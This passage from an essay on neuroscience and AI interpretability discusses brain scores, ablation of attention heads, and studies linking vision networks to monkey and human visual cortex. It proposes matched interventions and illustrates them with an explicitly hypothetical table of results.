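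One explanation fits all three results. Brain recordings of people reading reflect much general information about language. A network that loses this information gets worse at many linguistic tests, and units that carry a lot of it are important for processing text. But solving a particular puzzle also requires specific steps, such as working out which symbol comes next, and the heads that perform these steps needn't resemble a signal that mostly reflects how people look at the puzzle.

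Only Pinier and colleagues ranked components by brain score and then removed them to test whether the score indicates a component's importance. Their result doesn't apply to every kind of brain score, but it shows that this relationship can't be assumed. To claim that a brain-like head is important, a researcher has to remove it and measure the effect.

Researchers can also alter a network to learn what its brain score depends on. In the experiment that traced predictions of auditory cortex to word length, they changed the network and measured its brain score instead of its performance. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) recommends making such experiments routine. Toneva argues that a pretrained network is more like a mouse or a fruit fly than a conventional model of the brain, because nobody built it to express a hypothesis about how the brain works. Like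 those animals, it is a complex system whose workings researchers must first discover and can then alter to test ideas about causes.

The comparison between a network and a mouse is apt, except that mice share ancestors with people, which gives biologists a reason to expect many mouse parts to have human counterparts. Language models have no comparable link to brains, so researchers have to establish each correspondence separately.

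### Moving between the network and the brain

All these experiments altered only the network. Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, examine two studies of vision that connected a network to a brain more directly. They hold that explaining a mechanism means identifying its parts and operations and establishing which part performs which operation. They argue that similarity metrics alone can't do this. RSA results depend on the dissimilarity measure, and researchers seldom have a theoretical reason to prefer one. An encoding model combines many units into what amounts to a synthetic neuron, but the network itself may not use that combination to recognise objects.

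In the first study, from 2019, Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a vision network to control neurons in a monkey. They fitted an encoding model to recordings from V4, then used a program to search for images that the model predicted would have a chosen effect. Some of these images produced a stronger response at a recording site than any of the natural images had. Others were designed to activate one site while keeping activity at neighbouring sites low.

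Grujičić and Illari accept this as progress in control, since predicting responses to these unusual images is much harder than predicting responses to more photographs. But the researchers changed the images and measured the neurons, without tracing how the altered activity affected later brain areas or the monkey's behaviour. Pushing neurons beyond their normal range may also reveal little about what they do in ordinary vision. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence about what the neurons respond to, but hardly any about how the brain uses their responses.

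In the second study, from 2022, Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love learned a linear mapping from brain recordings of a visual area to one layer of a vision network. They then replaced the layer's activations with the converted recordings and checked whether the network could still name the object. This resembles stitching two networks together, with a brain in place of the first. Grujičić and Illari regard it as an advance because it tests whether the shared information can drive a decision, which a similarity score can't establish.

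The two studies imply different correspondences between network layers and visual areas. Bashivan and colleagues relied on the usual match between the order of the layers and the order of the areas. Sexton and Love found that every visual area they tested matched the late layers best. Grujičić and Illari conclude that researchers can now predict and control visual responses better but still lack a mechanistic explanation, because they disagree about which part of the network corresponds to which part of the brain.

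The conflict may be smaller than it looks. A late layer of an image classifier needs little more than information about the object's category, while an early layer needs fine detail about edges and their positions. If a linear mapping can extract even a rough category from an early visual area, it can supply a late layer with useful information. Reconstructing an early layer from noisy recordings would be much harder. Sexton and Love's result would then show that early areas contain category information, as they also conclude, but not that those areas perform the same operation as a late layer. That information might have reached the early areas through feedback from higher ones.

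### Matched interventions

None of these studies altered corresponding parts of a brain and a network and then compared the effects. Doing so is the most direct way to test the third condition for a functional analogy, that the rest of each system uses the two parts in the same way.

Suppose that head A in a language model resembles region A of the brain, and head B resembles region B. Researchers could silence each head in turn. They could also disrupt each region in volunteers for a short time with magnetic pulses, or study patients with damage there. Both people and model would take the same two tests, one on who did what to whom in a sentence and one on whether a verb agrees with its subject. These invented results, in percentage points of additional errors, would support both analogies:

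| Intervention | Who did what to whom | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing head A | 20 | 2 |
| Disrupting region A | 15 | 1 |
| Silencing head B | 1 | 18 |
| Disrupting region B | 2 | 12 |

Testing a second attention head against a second brain region is important because a single match proves little. Many kinds of damage impair sentence comprehension, both in models and in people. If removing each head produces the same selective errors as disrupting its matched region, general damage can't explain the pattern. Silencing other heads in the same layers would show whether the effect is specific to these two.

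The localiser study comes closest to such a comparison, but the effects of removing language units don't match those of brain damage. People with damage confined to the language network have serious difficulty with language, but they can often still do arithmetic, reason about causes and understand what others believe. According to AlKhamissi and colleagues, removing a model's language units leaves it unable to do any task presented in words. They point out that these models take only text as input, so a model that can't read an arithmetic problem can't solve it. A fairer test would present the problems without words to models that also take images.

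Matched interventions would be hard to carry out for single attention heads. Magnetic pulses affect a patch of cortex containing millions of neurons, and stroke damage doesn't follow the boundaries between regions. Over time, other parts of a patient's brain may also take over some of the damaged area's function, much as a backup head can in a network. Even if disrupting a head and a brain region caused identical errors, the two might work differently, because different operations can be equally necessary for the same task. Researchers would have to test this separately by changing the inputs to each and comparing the outputs.
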